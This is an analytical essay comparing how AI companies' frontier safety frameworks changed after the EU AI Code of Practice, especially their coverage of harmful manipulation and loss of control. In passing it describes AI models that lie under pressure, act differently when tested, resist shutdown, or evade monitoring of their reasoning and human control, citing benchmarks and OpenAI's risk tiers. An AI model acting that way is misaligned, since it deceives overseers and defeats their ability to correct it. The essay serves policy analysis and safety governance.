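The August version of the framework already contained this threshold, and AI Lab Watch's critique of that version, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. That goes slightly too far, because people overseeing an AI agent often have to rely on its account of what it has done, so a tendency to lie under pressure is relevant to control. But MASK does not test whether a model would resist being shut down, copy itself or interfere with monitoring. xAI itself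 acknowledged that a model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, which weakens such tests.

xAI also did not keep to the threshold. About a week after publishing the August framework, it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, according to the LessWrong version of the critique. xAI argued that the risk was low because the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and people would use it mainly for programming. This might be true, but the threshold does little to constrain xAI if the company can make such exceptions after seeing the results.

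xAI had promised to add thresholds based on other benchmarks. In June 2026 it removed both of the existing ones instead, along with the names of the benchmarks it had used. It now says that it reviews "risk tiers for each systemic risk category" without publishing any of them.

The removal may not have made xAI less compliant, because Measure 4.1 of the Code requires tiers that describe a model's capabilities, and neither a refusal rate nor an honesty score does that. xAI may have replaced the two numbers with such tiers in the version it gives the AI Office. The public version also lacks the changelog and the forecasts of future capabilities that the Code requires in the full framework. People outside the AI Office can now see that xAI covers more risks, but they know less than before about what would stop a release.

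### Meta's refusal and the Commission's reply

Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code came out, that it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He objected mainly that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and that some of its measures went far beyond the scope of the AI Act (Kroet, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He warned that this overreach would "throttle" the development and deployment of advanced models in Europe and hold back European companies that wanted to build on them.

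Kaplan cited a "Stop the Clock" petition in which 40 large businesses asked for a pause in implementing the rules (Jackson, 2025, *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook*).

Kaplan didn't say which measures he meant, so it's unclear from his statement whether Meta objected to the list of risks. He may have been thinking mainly of copyright, as xAI was. His complaint about scope is partly justified for the safety chapter, since Article 55 names no particular risks and doesn't mention risk tiers. His complaint about uncertainty fits the list less well, because a company that has to assess four named risks knows more about what regulators expect than one that has only the phrase "systemic risks."

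Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier called the Code "a voluntary tool, but a solid benchmark" in a reply quoted by AiNews. He added that companies that did not sign might face more scrutiny from the AI Office. The Brussels Times' *Meta will not sign EU AI code of conduct* attributes the same reply to a spokesperson talking to Politico.

The word "benchmark" suggests that the Commission would measure other approaches, including Meta's, against the Code. Meta was already building models large enough for this to apply. AiNews cites an estimate of 5 × 10^25 operations for training Llama 4, five times the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Because Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it has until August 2027 to bring that model into compliance, but it does not get the same extra time for Llama 4's successors.

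Refusing also left Meta out of the Signatory Taskforce, a group chaired by the AI Office in which signatories discuss how to apply the Code consistently. Competitors that signed can help shape how the Code is interpreted, while Meta has to guess at those interpretations.

### Meta's two frameworks

Meta published its first framework on 3 February 2025. A forum post from that week, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, lists the six catastrophic outcomes the framework covered, all in cybersecurity or in chemical and biological weapons.

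Version 1.1 of Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) still has only the two original domains. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) dates this version to 14 July 2025, after the Code's publication and before Kaplan's announcement. Meta's change log omits it, so it's unclear what the company changed.

The larger revision is dated 7 April 2026, and Meta announced it the next day. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, version 2, adds loss of control as a third domain and changes much else:

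| Feature | Frontier AI Framework, 2025 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk domains | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological | The same two, plus loss of control |
| Risks named for further study | None | Radiological and nuclear; physical autonomy; more forms of loss of control |
| Main test for a critical risk | Model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario | Model could "substantially contribute" to one during continued development |
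| Response to a critical risk | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
| Response to a high risk | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Compute threshold for coverage | None | 10^26 operations, as an alternative to a capability test |

Meta made its critical threshold easier to reach and softened the labels for its response at the high and critical levels. A model no longer has to be essential to a threat scenario to count as a critical risk, but Meta can continue at every level if it has validated enough safeguards. The old framework also allowed Meta to reduce a model's risk and then proceed, so the change in labels is smaller than it looks.

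Meta's compute threshold is ten times the AI Act's, so a model the size of Llama 4 could count as a systemic-risk model under European law but fall below Meta's threshold. Meta's framework would still cover the model if Meta expected it to be more capable than the company's existing models in one of the three domains.

### Why Meta added loss of control

Meta promises in version 2 to justify every modification in its change log, but the entry for loss of control gives no reason. Meta came closest to giving one in its 8 April announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), where it wrote that as models become more advanced, it is evaluating how they perform when given greater autonomy and whether the controls on that behaviour work. It mentioned neither the Code nor any law.

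The wording of Meta's framework suggests that the company had regulation in mind. Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which people lose, and can't feasibly regain, the ability to "direct, modify, contain, or shut down" AI systems that could have a significant effect on the world. The Code uses three of those four verbs, in the same order.

The resemblance to the Code is stronger in the rules for reviewing the framework. Meta will now review it at least every twelve months, or sooner if it has reason to think that the framework is inadequate or that staff aren't following it. The review will also look ahead to the next twelve months. Measure 1.3 of the Code has the same elements. Meta's 2025 framework set no fixed interval for reviews. But Meta also describes the danger from autonomous physical systems as arising "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision",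 a phrase that appears in California's definition of catastrophic risk. Meta had more than one rulebook to draw on, so the Code alone may not explain the changes.

Meta's approach to loss of control is more developed than xAI's. It doesn't try to list every disaster that might follow, because many may be impossible to foresee. It asks which safeguards would have to fail first, and currently covers two such failures:

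- people can no longer evaluate a model's safety before deployment, because development moves too fast or test results stop predicting real behaviour;
- people can no longer monitor a model reliably while it is running.

Meta tests models in two stages. It first checks whether a model has the basic abilities that either failure would require. If it does, Meta runs more complex and realistic tests, which also assess whether the model is inclined to use those abilities.

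Meta also cites MASK, giving a score of at least 40% as an example of its criteria for accepting risk. If that score is the share of cases in which the model doesn't lie, Meta's limit is looser than the one xAI dropped, since it would allow lying in up to 60% of cases. The score is one piece of evidence among several, and it applies once a model has reached certain levels of capability.

The new domain also appears in Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which covers the language model that Meta released with the new framework, and in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, published in July 2026.

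### How Meta's criteria keep manipulation out

Both of Meta's frameworks admit a risk only if it meets four criteria:

- **Plausible:** Meta can identify a causal path to the outcome and define at least one scenario that it can simulate.
- **Catastrophic:** the harm would be large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- **Net new:** nobody could currently bring about the outcome at that scale, with those people or at that cost, using existing tools.
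- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the catastrophic effects immediately, or there would be no feasible way to remedy them.

A political group might use a model to hold months of personalised conversations with a million voters and raise support for its policy by several points. This scenario is plausible enough, because researchers can simulate the conversations with volunteers, although they would struggle to simulate the election. It might be catastrophic, depending on the policy. It is probably net new, because no campaign could afford enough human canvassers to hold those conversations. Version 2 makes the net-new criterion easier to meet by comparing the outcome with what people could do without general-purpose AI. Under the 2025 wording, Meta could have argued that rival models were among the "existing tools".

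The harm seems to fail the fourth criterion. It is not instantaneous, because opinions shift gradually over the months of the campaign. It also seems at least partly remediable, since opponents can answer the arguments, journalists can expose the operation, and voters can change their minds before the next election.

In version 2, Meta accepts this consequence in general terms, acknowledging that some catastrophic harms may unfold gradually or be partially remediable. It calls these harms serious but leaves them to "other safety and integrity processes" outside the framework. Meta doesn't name manipulation, so applying this to voters is an inference from the criteria.

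Some kinds of manipulation could still meet the criterion. A model that helped someone deceive a head of government during a military crisis could contribute to an irreversible decision within an hour. The Code's definition covers this case because it includes manipulation of high-stakes decision-makers. It is also arguable whether the harm in the election example can be remedied. The losing side can campaign again, but the winner may take irreversible actions during several years in office.

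Meta also reads the criterion more generously for other risks. It assumes that a loss of control would lead to catastrophe "eventually" rather than instantaneously. Loss of control seems to qualify because it is irremediable, since Meta's definition requires that people can't feasibly regain control.

Large-scale scams are a closer comparison. Both frameworks include them as a cybersecurity outcome, and Meta mentions "pig butchering", in which a fraudster spends weeks or months gaining a victim's trust before taking their money. Version 2 refers to automated targeting, invented personalities and grooming, which are slow methods of personalised deception. The framework presumably covers them because they lead to financial losses that are measurable and hard to recover.

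Meta therefore already plans to assess some of the abilities that matter for manipulation. If its experts decided that gaining a victim's trust was one of the main bottlenecks for scammers, they would have to test how well a model could do it. But they are looking for financial loss or casualties, so a model that was excellent at changing political beliefs but poor at moving money might not raise concern under this heading.

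Manipulation is also missing from the risks that Meta has set aside for later. Version 2 has a section for outcomes that may be catastrophic but nobody can yet evaluate well enough. It covers radiological and nuclear risks, physical autonomy (such as swarms of drones), and further ways of losing control. One of these is the erosion of human oversight as people come to depend on AI, which Meta says "can be gradual". So Meta will investigate a gradual harm if it considers it important enough. The difficulty of measuring manipulation can't explain the omission either, because this section is for risks that are hard to measure.

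Meta's "other processes" may partly address this risk. The company has long experience of policing its own platforms, and it tested Muse Spark for ideological bias before releasing it. But a model that gives balanced answers by default may still be very persuasive when someone instructs it to argue for one side. Rules for Facebook and Instagram also have little effect on conversations elsewhere, especially if Meta releases a model's weights and other people run it on their own computers.

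Meta therefore needs to explain this omission to the AI Office, because the Commission's July 2026 list, reported by Xinhua, includes harmful manipulation and makes no exception for companies that refused the Code. Meta could answer that it manages the risk outside its framework, but it would have to provide evidence of how it does so.

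## Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic after signing

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed the whole Code, and by mid-2026 each had published a document that at least named the four specified risks. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, added manipulation to its existing framework. OpenAI and Anthropic put it in separate documents written for regulators, not in their main frameworks.

### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

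Google DeepMind builds its framework around "critical capability levels", the points at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Version 3.0, introduced on 22 September 2025, added a level for harmful manipulation. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes a model at this level as having powerful manipulative abilities that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in identified high-stakes contexts. These changes would occur over the course of people's interactions with the model and could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

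Under these conditions, a model that persuades millions of people to switch toothpaste would not reach the level, because the context isn't high-stakes. The word "additional" also seems to exclude harm that would happen without the model. But the definition refers to expected harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a model could reach the level by making a huge disaster slightly more likely. If a war would kill a million people, a model that raised its probability by 0.1 percentage points would add 1,000 expected deaths.

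Google DeepMind's definition is close to the Code's, and both cover influence through long conversations. The Code refers to large populations and high-stakes decision-makers, whereas Google DeepMind refers to contexts, so what its definition covers depends on which contexts the company identifies. Google DeepMind's definition covers only misuse, as does xAI's later one.

Before releasing a model that has reached a critical level, Google DeepMind reviews a "safety case", a detailed analysis showing how the company has reduced the risk to a manageable level. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) describes earlier steps. When a model crosses an "alert threshold", staff assess how close it is to the critical level and plan safeguards. Manipulation therefore goes through the same kind of review as biological weapons or cyber-attacks. For advanced AI research abilities, the company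 also reviews large-scale internal deployments, but it did not extend that rule to manipulation.

### Whether Google DeepMind was following the Code

Flynn and colleagues do not mention the Code. They write that the new level "builds on and operationalizes" the company's own research into how generative AI manipulates people. For the update as a whole, they also credit outside experts, lessons from earlier versions and evolving best practices.

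Google DeepMind's research probably explains how it could write a threshold for manipulation when Microsoft, five months later, could not. It explains less well why Google DeepMind added the risk when it did. The company left manipulation out of version 2.0 of its framework in February 2025, when two drafts of the Code already listed it. It added the risk ten weeks after the final Code came out and seven weeks after the AI Act's duties began to apply.

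The wording also suggests that the drafters had the Code in mind. Flynn and colleagues write about misaligned models interfering with people's ability to "direct, modify or shut down" their operations, the same three verbs that Microsoft, xAI and Meta later used. They describe identifying risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable, which is the order of the Code's commitments. The overview of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) refers to "Frontier AI Safety and Security Frameworks", and the Code calls the document it requires a "Safety and Security Framework".

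These similarities mostly concern loss of control and procedure. Google DeepMind defines manipulation largely in its own words. The most likely explanation is that the company based the manipulation level on its research and the Code gave it a reason to include the level that autumn, but Google DeepMind has confirmed only the role of its research.

Coverage of loss of control was less settled. The Future of Life Institute described misalignment in version 3.0 as an "exploratory" risk, separate from misuse risks and automated AI research.

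Google DeepMind revised its framework again on 17 April 2026. Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds "tracked capability levels" in certain domains to identify less extreme risks earlier, merges misalignment with AI research, and describes the company's risk management in more detail. Manipulation remains on the list. An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judges the revision an improvement overall, especially the new levels, but criticises the new governance section as thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

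### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI moved in the opposite direction before it signed. Its 2023 Preparedness Framework committed it to evaluating models in several tracked categories, including persuasion. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes the threshold for a "critical" persuasion rating, which concerned content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests.

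OpenAI had promised not to release a model rated above "medium", and its recent models had already reached "medium" for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). If a later model had been rated one level higher, OpenAI would have had to reduce the risk or hold back the model.

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework. In the same revision, it began to allow the release of models with "high" capabilities if it had sufficient safeguards, so a high persuasion score would no longer have ruled out a release. This makes it less likely that OpenAI dropped the category because it expected a model to fail the test.

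OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria for tracking a capability. Four closely match Meta's, and the fifth is that the risk must be measurable. OpenAI credits Meta's framework as a partial source in a footnote. The criteria Meta uses to exclude manipulation from its framework therefore also shaped OpenAI's, although only OpenAI later signed the Code.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and pointed to its definition of severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Manipulating an election might not directly cause either, even if it seriously harmed democracy. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and mentioned its support for standards and state laws on labelling the origin of AI-generated content.

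OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would instead manage persuasion through the Model Spec (its public rules for how models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse such as influence operations.

The choice divided experts. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) quote an anonymous AI safety researcher who considered terms of service a reasonable way to deal with the risk. The researcher argued that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon. Oren Etzioni, founder of an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, called the downgrade a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Mowshowitz accepted that society has to respond to persuasive AI but argued that OpenAI should still track it.

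Monitoring lets investigators study actual campaigns instead of guessing from short experiments with volunteers. But they usually find a campaign after it has reached some of its targets, and they learn little about what the next model could do, which is a reason to do both monitoring and experiments. OpenAI also left persuasion out of its research categories, which are meant for risks it can't yet measure well.

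Once the Code was final, OpenAI announced in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* that it intended to sign, provided the AI Board approved the text. Signing would commit it to assessing a risk that it had removed from its own framework a few months earlier, just after the Code's third draft came out.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI did not put persuasion back into its Preparedness Framework. On 28 May 2026 it published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has the same name as Microsoft's. OpenAI uses it as its framework under California's SB 53 and as the public summary that the Code requires. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and that the new document applies relevant parts of it to specific legal obligations.

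OpenAI's new framework names all four of the Code's risks. Its definitions of CBRN and cyber offence follow the Code almost word for word, including the reference to accidents. Its definition of loss of control combines the Code's three verbs with language that matches SB 53 about models acting autonomously in ways that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them. Its definition of manipulation uses the Code's phrase "strategic distortion" and gives influence operations and election interference as examples, but leaves out the Code's mention of high-stakes decision-makers.

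OpenAI also uses a much lower bar for severe harm here than in the Preparedness Framework. The bar is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, the same figures as in SB 53.

OpenAI then treats the four risks very differently. It sets three tiers each for CBRN and cyber offence, and the upper two closely follow the "high" and "critical" thresholds in the Preparedness Framework. For example, a model reaches CBRN tier 2 if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, which is nearly the same wording OpenAI used in April 2025. Nuclear and radiological risks still have no specific tiers. OpenAI explains that it can't fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting.

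Loss of control is where the document adds most. The Preparedness Framework had thresholds only for AI self-improvement, and treated the ability to evade safeguards or underperform on tests as a subject for research. The new tiers combine autonomy with deception:

- **Tier 1:** the model completes complex tasks but falls short of human experts, and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios.
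- **Tier 2:** the model roughly matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade several kinds of evaluation, including monitoring of its written reasoning.
- **Tier 3:** the model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading human control.

Because tier 2 joins the two abilities, a model that was excellent at deception but mediocre at long projects would not clearly meet its description, although it might still be dangerous. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

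OpenAI's public framework has a heading for manipulation in its section on risk tiers but defines no tiers under it. Measure 4.1 of the Code requires them, and Microsoft's public framework lacks them too, though the version of OpenAI's framework that the AI Office receives could contain them. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as "exploratory due to its nascency as a systemic risk area" and repeats that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. It estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three risks but not for manipulation.

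"Nascency" is a weak reason for OpenAI to give. The company had included persuasion in its framework in 2023, defined a critical threshold for it and rated models on it. It had more experience of the problem than most developers and could have published its old thresholds as a provisional starting point, although it may have decided that its earlier ratings were poor, and persuasion is not quite the same as coordinated manipulation.

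The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index recorded no manipulation domain for OpenAI because its entry was based on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. With OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework and xAI's June revision included, all but Meta of the index's five companies with public frameworks named the Code's four risks. Only two of those four companies gave manipulation more than a definition and a statement of intent, or three if xAI's general assessment procedure counts.

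OpenAI gave a broader account of its compliance on 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission gained its power to impose fines. *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) cites both frameworks, along with OpenAI's system cards and outside testing, as evidence of how the company follows the Code. Its one detailed example is cybersecurity, where OpenAI gives legitimate defenders access to more capable models and works with European cyber agencies. The article does not discuss CBRN, loss of control or harmful manipulation. It does describe work on labelling AI-generated images and audio, which may help people recognise some propaganda but doesn't measure how persuasive a model is.

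### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic has been more open about dividing its commitments in this way. Its voluntary framework initially stayed narrow after the company announced that it intended to sign the Code. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) reported capability thresholds only for CBRN weapons and autonomous AI research. It said it also studied cybersecurity and election integrity, but had no thresholds for them.

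In December 2025 Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, shortly before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) described it as the first such plan from a major AI company. In the announcement, Anthropic listed cyber offence, CBRN threats, and the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control. Neither the announcement nor the Bloomberg Government article listed harmful manipulation.

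By March 2026 the compliance framework included manipulation. In its July 2026 summary, Anthropic (2026) lists manipulation alongside the other risks and says the framework has a tiered system for evaluating models against them. The summary gives only the framework's December publication date, so a reader could assume that manipulation had been included from the start.

Anthropic first wrote its compliance framework as California's deadline approached, and apparently left out manipulation, the one risk that the Code lists and SB 53 does not. It added manipulation within about three months. When it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, Anthropic said it addresses requirements from the EU's Code, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act through documents including the compliance framework. It has not said which of the three led it to add manipulation, but the Code is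 the most likely.

The voluntary policy took a different course. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. Its thresholds cover:

- help with known chemical or biological weapons;
- help with new ones, at the level of a scarce world-leading specialist;
- misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, where a model could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely;
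- automated research in fields such as weapons development, energy, robotics and AI itself.

This list is wider on loss of control than it was in August 2025 and narrower on CBRN, because radiological and nuclear weapons no longer have a threshold. Cyber offence and manipulation have none either. Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most "rather than expand it to address every obligation we face". It uses separate documents where the law requires something more or different.

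### Whether a separate document is enough

What OpenAI and Anthropic did supports the hypothesis that some developers kept a shorter voluntary list and dealt elsewhere with the risks the law required them to cover. Google DeepMind instead added manipulation to its main framework, as did Microsoft and xAI.

| Document | CBRN | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
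| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes: misalignment, with AI research | Yes |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Partly: chemical and biological | Yes | Partly: AI self-improvement | No |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Yes, but no nuclear or radiological tiers | Yes | Yes: mostly exploratory tiers | Named, but no tiers |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Partly: chemical and biological | No | Yes: misaligned AI, plus automated research | No |
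| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The voluntary lists cover fewer of the Code's four risks, but the companies' frameworks go beyond the Code in other ways. Anthropic's threshold for automated research extends to energy and robotics, which the Code doesn't mention. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework can apply to a model regardless of the computing power used to train it, whereas the legal duties depend partly on compute.

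A separate document can satisfy the Code in principle, because the Code doesn't require the framework to be the company's best-known policy. OpenAI has also given its compliance document some formal backing. OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for following the Code, and its board oversees systemic risk. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and to write and carry out a plan to fix any breach of the Code it finds.

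Keeping the documents separate may also help a company preserve the stricter parts of its voluntary policy, because it can meet the legal minimum in the other document. Microsoft, which has a single framework, replaced its six-monthly reviews with yearly ones when it aligned that framework with regulation.

A company can change its voluntary framework without anyone's permission, as OpenAI did when it removed persuasion from its own. Anthropic once committed to reducing the risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026, it has separated its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. In the December announcement, Anthropic argued that legal requirements stop companies from quietly abandoning their safety practices when competition increases. By that reasoning, commitments to address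 manipulation may be more secure in a document that regulators can enforce.

The objection is that the important decisions still happen under the voluntary framework. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model, "under our Preparedness Framework". The Frontier Governance Framework had been public for ten weeks and contained an almost identical cyber tier, but OpenAI didn't use it to explain the decision. Under the Preparedness Framework, a "critical" finding requires safeguards during development as well as before release. Manipulation can't lead to such a finding because that framework doesn't cover it.

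OpenAI's compliance document fits the same pattern. It is most detailed on CBRN and cyber offence, for which OpenAI already had thresholds. It sets only tentative tiers for deception and evasion, which had been research topics, and none for manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework excludes. Samadi similarly reads the document as existing preparedness work translated into more legal language.

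Anthropic is less exposed to this objection because its compliance framework has tiers for manipulation. But its Responsible Scaling Policy governs the Risk Reports, which explain whether the company should continue developing and deploying its models. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months and, according to Samadi, its chief executive must approve them. The reports focus mainly on the catastrophic threats that the policy prioritises. A model could therefore reach a manipulation tier under the compliance framework while the more senior Risk Report process concentrated on weapons, sabotage and automated research. Anthropic could prevent this by sending the compliance findings to the people responsible for the Risk Reports, and it may already do so.

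Whether a result on manipulation can stop a release probably matters more than the number of documents. Google DeepMind has a threshold that leads to a review before launch, and Anthropic has tiers that could serve the same purpose. OpenAI promises to hold back a model if the risk is unacceptable, but it has not published a level of manipulative ability at which it would do so.

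## Separating the Code's effect from other causes

Harmful manipulation is the most useful of the four specified risks for judging the Code's influence, because American laws from the same period don't cover it. By the end of June 2026, five of the six large developers that signed the safety chapter had added manipulation to a public document, while Meta, which didn't sign, had not. This pattern is consistent with the Code having an effect, but with so few companies it could also be chance.

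### Other reasons to widen a framework

Several other developments could have led companies to cover more risks:

- **The Seoul commitments:** in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks by February 2025.
- **SB 53:** California enacted this law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.
- **The RAISE Act:** New York's governor signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.
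- **SB 315:** Illinois's governor signed this law on 6 July 2026, and it also takes effect in January 2027, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains.
- **Industry guidance:** the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, publishes reports on which risks frameworks should cover and how to set thresholds.
- **More capable models:** risks that seemed remote in early 2025 may have looked closer a year later.

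The frameworks exist because of the Seoul commitments, and Microsoft still writes that its framework "has its genesis" in them. But the commitments don't explain why Microsoft, Meta and xAI changed their lists of risks in 2026, because the text named no particular risks and all three companies had already met its deadline.

The Forum's influence is harder to assess. Microsoft says it draws on the Forum's report on risk taxonomy and thresholds, but in its change log it links industry standards only to the timing of its deeper assessments, not to the two new risks.

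Illinois's SB 315 came too late to explain most of the changes. Microsoft, Meta and xAI had all revised their frameworks before the governor signed it. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, does not require developers to publish a framework until January 2028.

Growing capabilities are a more serious alternative explanation. Meta presented its April 2026 revision as a way for its protections to "keep pace" with its models. Microsoft's framework tracks capabilities it believes could emerge in the short to medium term, and leaves more speculative ones to research. Under that criterion, Microsoft should have added loss of control and manipulation only if it thought they could emerge fairly soon.

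This explanation works better for loss of control than for manipulation. Every leading developer's models became more capable, yet OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and Anthropic has kept manipulation out of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic also left manipulation out of the priority risks in a proposal for regulating frontier developers, which were biological weapons, cyber operations, loss of control and automated research.

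### What the American laws cover

xAI's December 2025 framework quoted SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk". The definition covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyber-attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The only crimes that count are murder, assault, extortion and theft, according to the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025).

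Manipulation is not on the list, and most forms of it would not fit under another heading. Suppose a campaign group uses a model to change the minds of a million voters. Nobody dies or loses property, and the effect builds up over many conversations, so it would be difficult to describe as a single incident. Even if the election led to a disaster, the clause on acting without oversight would probably not apply, because the group would have been directing the model.

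The definition covers two kinds of deception, though neither is what the Code mainly means by manipulation. It counts "theft by false pretense", so a model that acted on its own to defraud people of more than $1 billion in a single incident could qualify. A model that deceived its developer to escape supervision could also qualify, because it would be evading control.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) started with a different definition. It covered "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a CBRN weapon or from a model committing a crime with no meaningful human intervention. The act included evading control only among the possibilities that developers had to examine in their testing, not as a separate route to critical harm.

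The 2026 amendment to New York's RAISE Act replaced "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk", according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) uses the same three categories and the same figures as California's law. The Future of Privacy Forum calls the two definitions identical in its *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The engrossed Illinois bill also uses this definition.

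| The Code's risk | SB 53, amended RAISE Act and SB 315 | Original RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CBRN | Covered: expert-level help with a weapon | Covered: creation or use of a weapon |
| Cyber offence | Partly: attacks without meaningful human oversight | Partly: only as a crime without human intervention |
| Loss of control | Covered: evading the developer's or user's control | In the testing duty only |
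| Harmful manipulation | Not covered | Not covered |

The Code's and California's definitions overlap only loosely on cyber offence. If a criminal gang used a model to find vulnerabilities and then carried out the attack itself, the Code's definition would cover the model's help, but California's probably would not, because people supervised the attack. This difference has had little visible effect on frameworks, since most large developers already covered human-led attacks.

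One provision of SB 53 could indirectly lead developers to cover manipulation. It requires a framework to describe how the developer incorporates international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A developer could decide that the Code counts as one of these, although the statute doesn't mention the Code. The first frameworks that xAI and Anthropic wrote for California suggest that neither company read the provision this way. xAI wrote in December 2025 that its framework was not limited to catastrophic risk as California defines it, so the framework could have covered manipulation, but it didn't.

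### The comparison across companies

Given these definitions, if the Code has an effect of its own, manipulation should appear in the documents of companies that signed the safety chapter but not in Meta's. Loss of control should appear in both sets of documents, because California requires it too.

The table uses a generous rule: a company covers a risk if any of the company's public documents names it. A threshold for automated AI research does not by itself count as covering loss of control.

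| Company | Signed the safety chapter? | Manipulation | Loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Yes | Added February 2026: match | Added February 2026: match |
| Amazon | Yes | Absent: miss | Automated research only: miss |
| xAI | Yes | Added June 2026: match | Present since February 2025: match |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Added September 2025: match | Partly present before the Code, later widened: match |
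| OpenAI | Yes | Added May 2026, in a separate document: match | Added May 2026, in a separate document: match |
| Anthropic | Yes | Added by March 2026, in a separate document: match | Added December 2025, in a separate document: match |
| Meta | No | Absent: match | Added April 2026: match |

The prediction is right in twelve of fourteen cases, and both misses involve Amazon. It is right in six of the eight cases that involve Microsoft, Amazon, xAI or Meta.

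Some of the twelve matches are less informative than others. xAI named loss of control before either the Code or SB 53 was final, and Google DeepMind already covered deceptive alignment, so their results in that column show little about what either set of rules changed.

The count for manipulation also depends on what qualifies as coverage. Under the generous rule, six of the seven companies match. If only a company's main framework counts, OpenAI and Anthropic no longer match and the total falls to four. Requiring a published threshold or tiers for manipulation would exclude at least Microsoft, which has set no public criteria for the risk, and xAI, which doesn't publish its tiers. The Code therefore seems to have done more to get companies to name manipulation than to get them to publish a level at which they would act.

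Amazon doesn't fit either explanation well. It signed the Code but did not add manipulation to its public list, which it should have done if the Code led signatories to widen their lists. It also went no further than automated research, although a company responding to California's law by covering loss of control would probably have done so. One possible reason is that SB 53 applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold. Amazon could have a model that falls under the European rules but not the Californian ones, or none that falls under either.

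### Evidence from individual companies

The order of a single company's changes is better evidence of the Code's effect than a comparison between companies, because most differences between companies don't affect it. In December 2025, xAI and Anthropic each published a document for California that covered loss of control but apparently not manipulation. Both added manipulation within about six months, while California's definition stayed the same. xAI credited the Code for its revised list.

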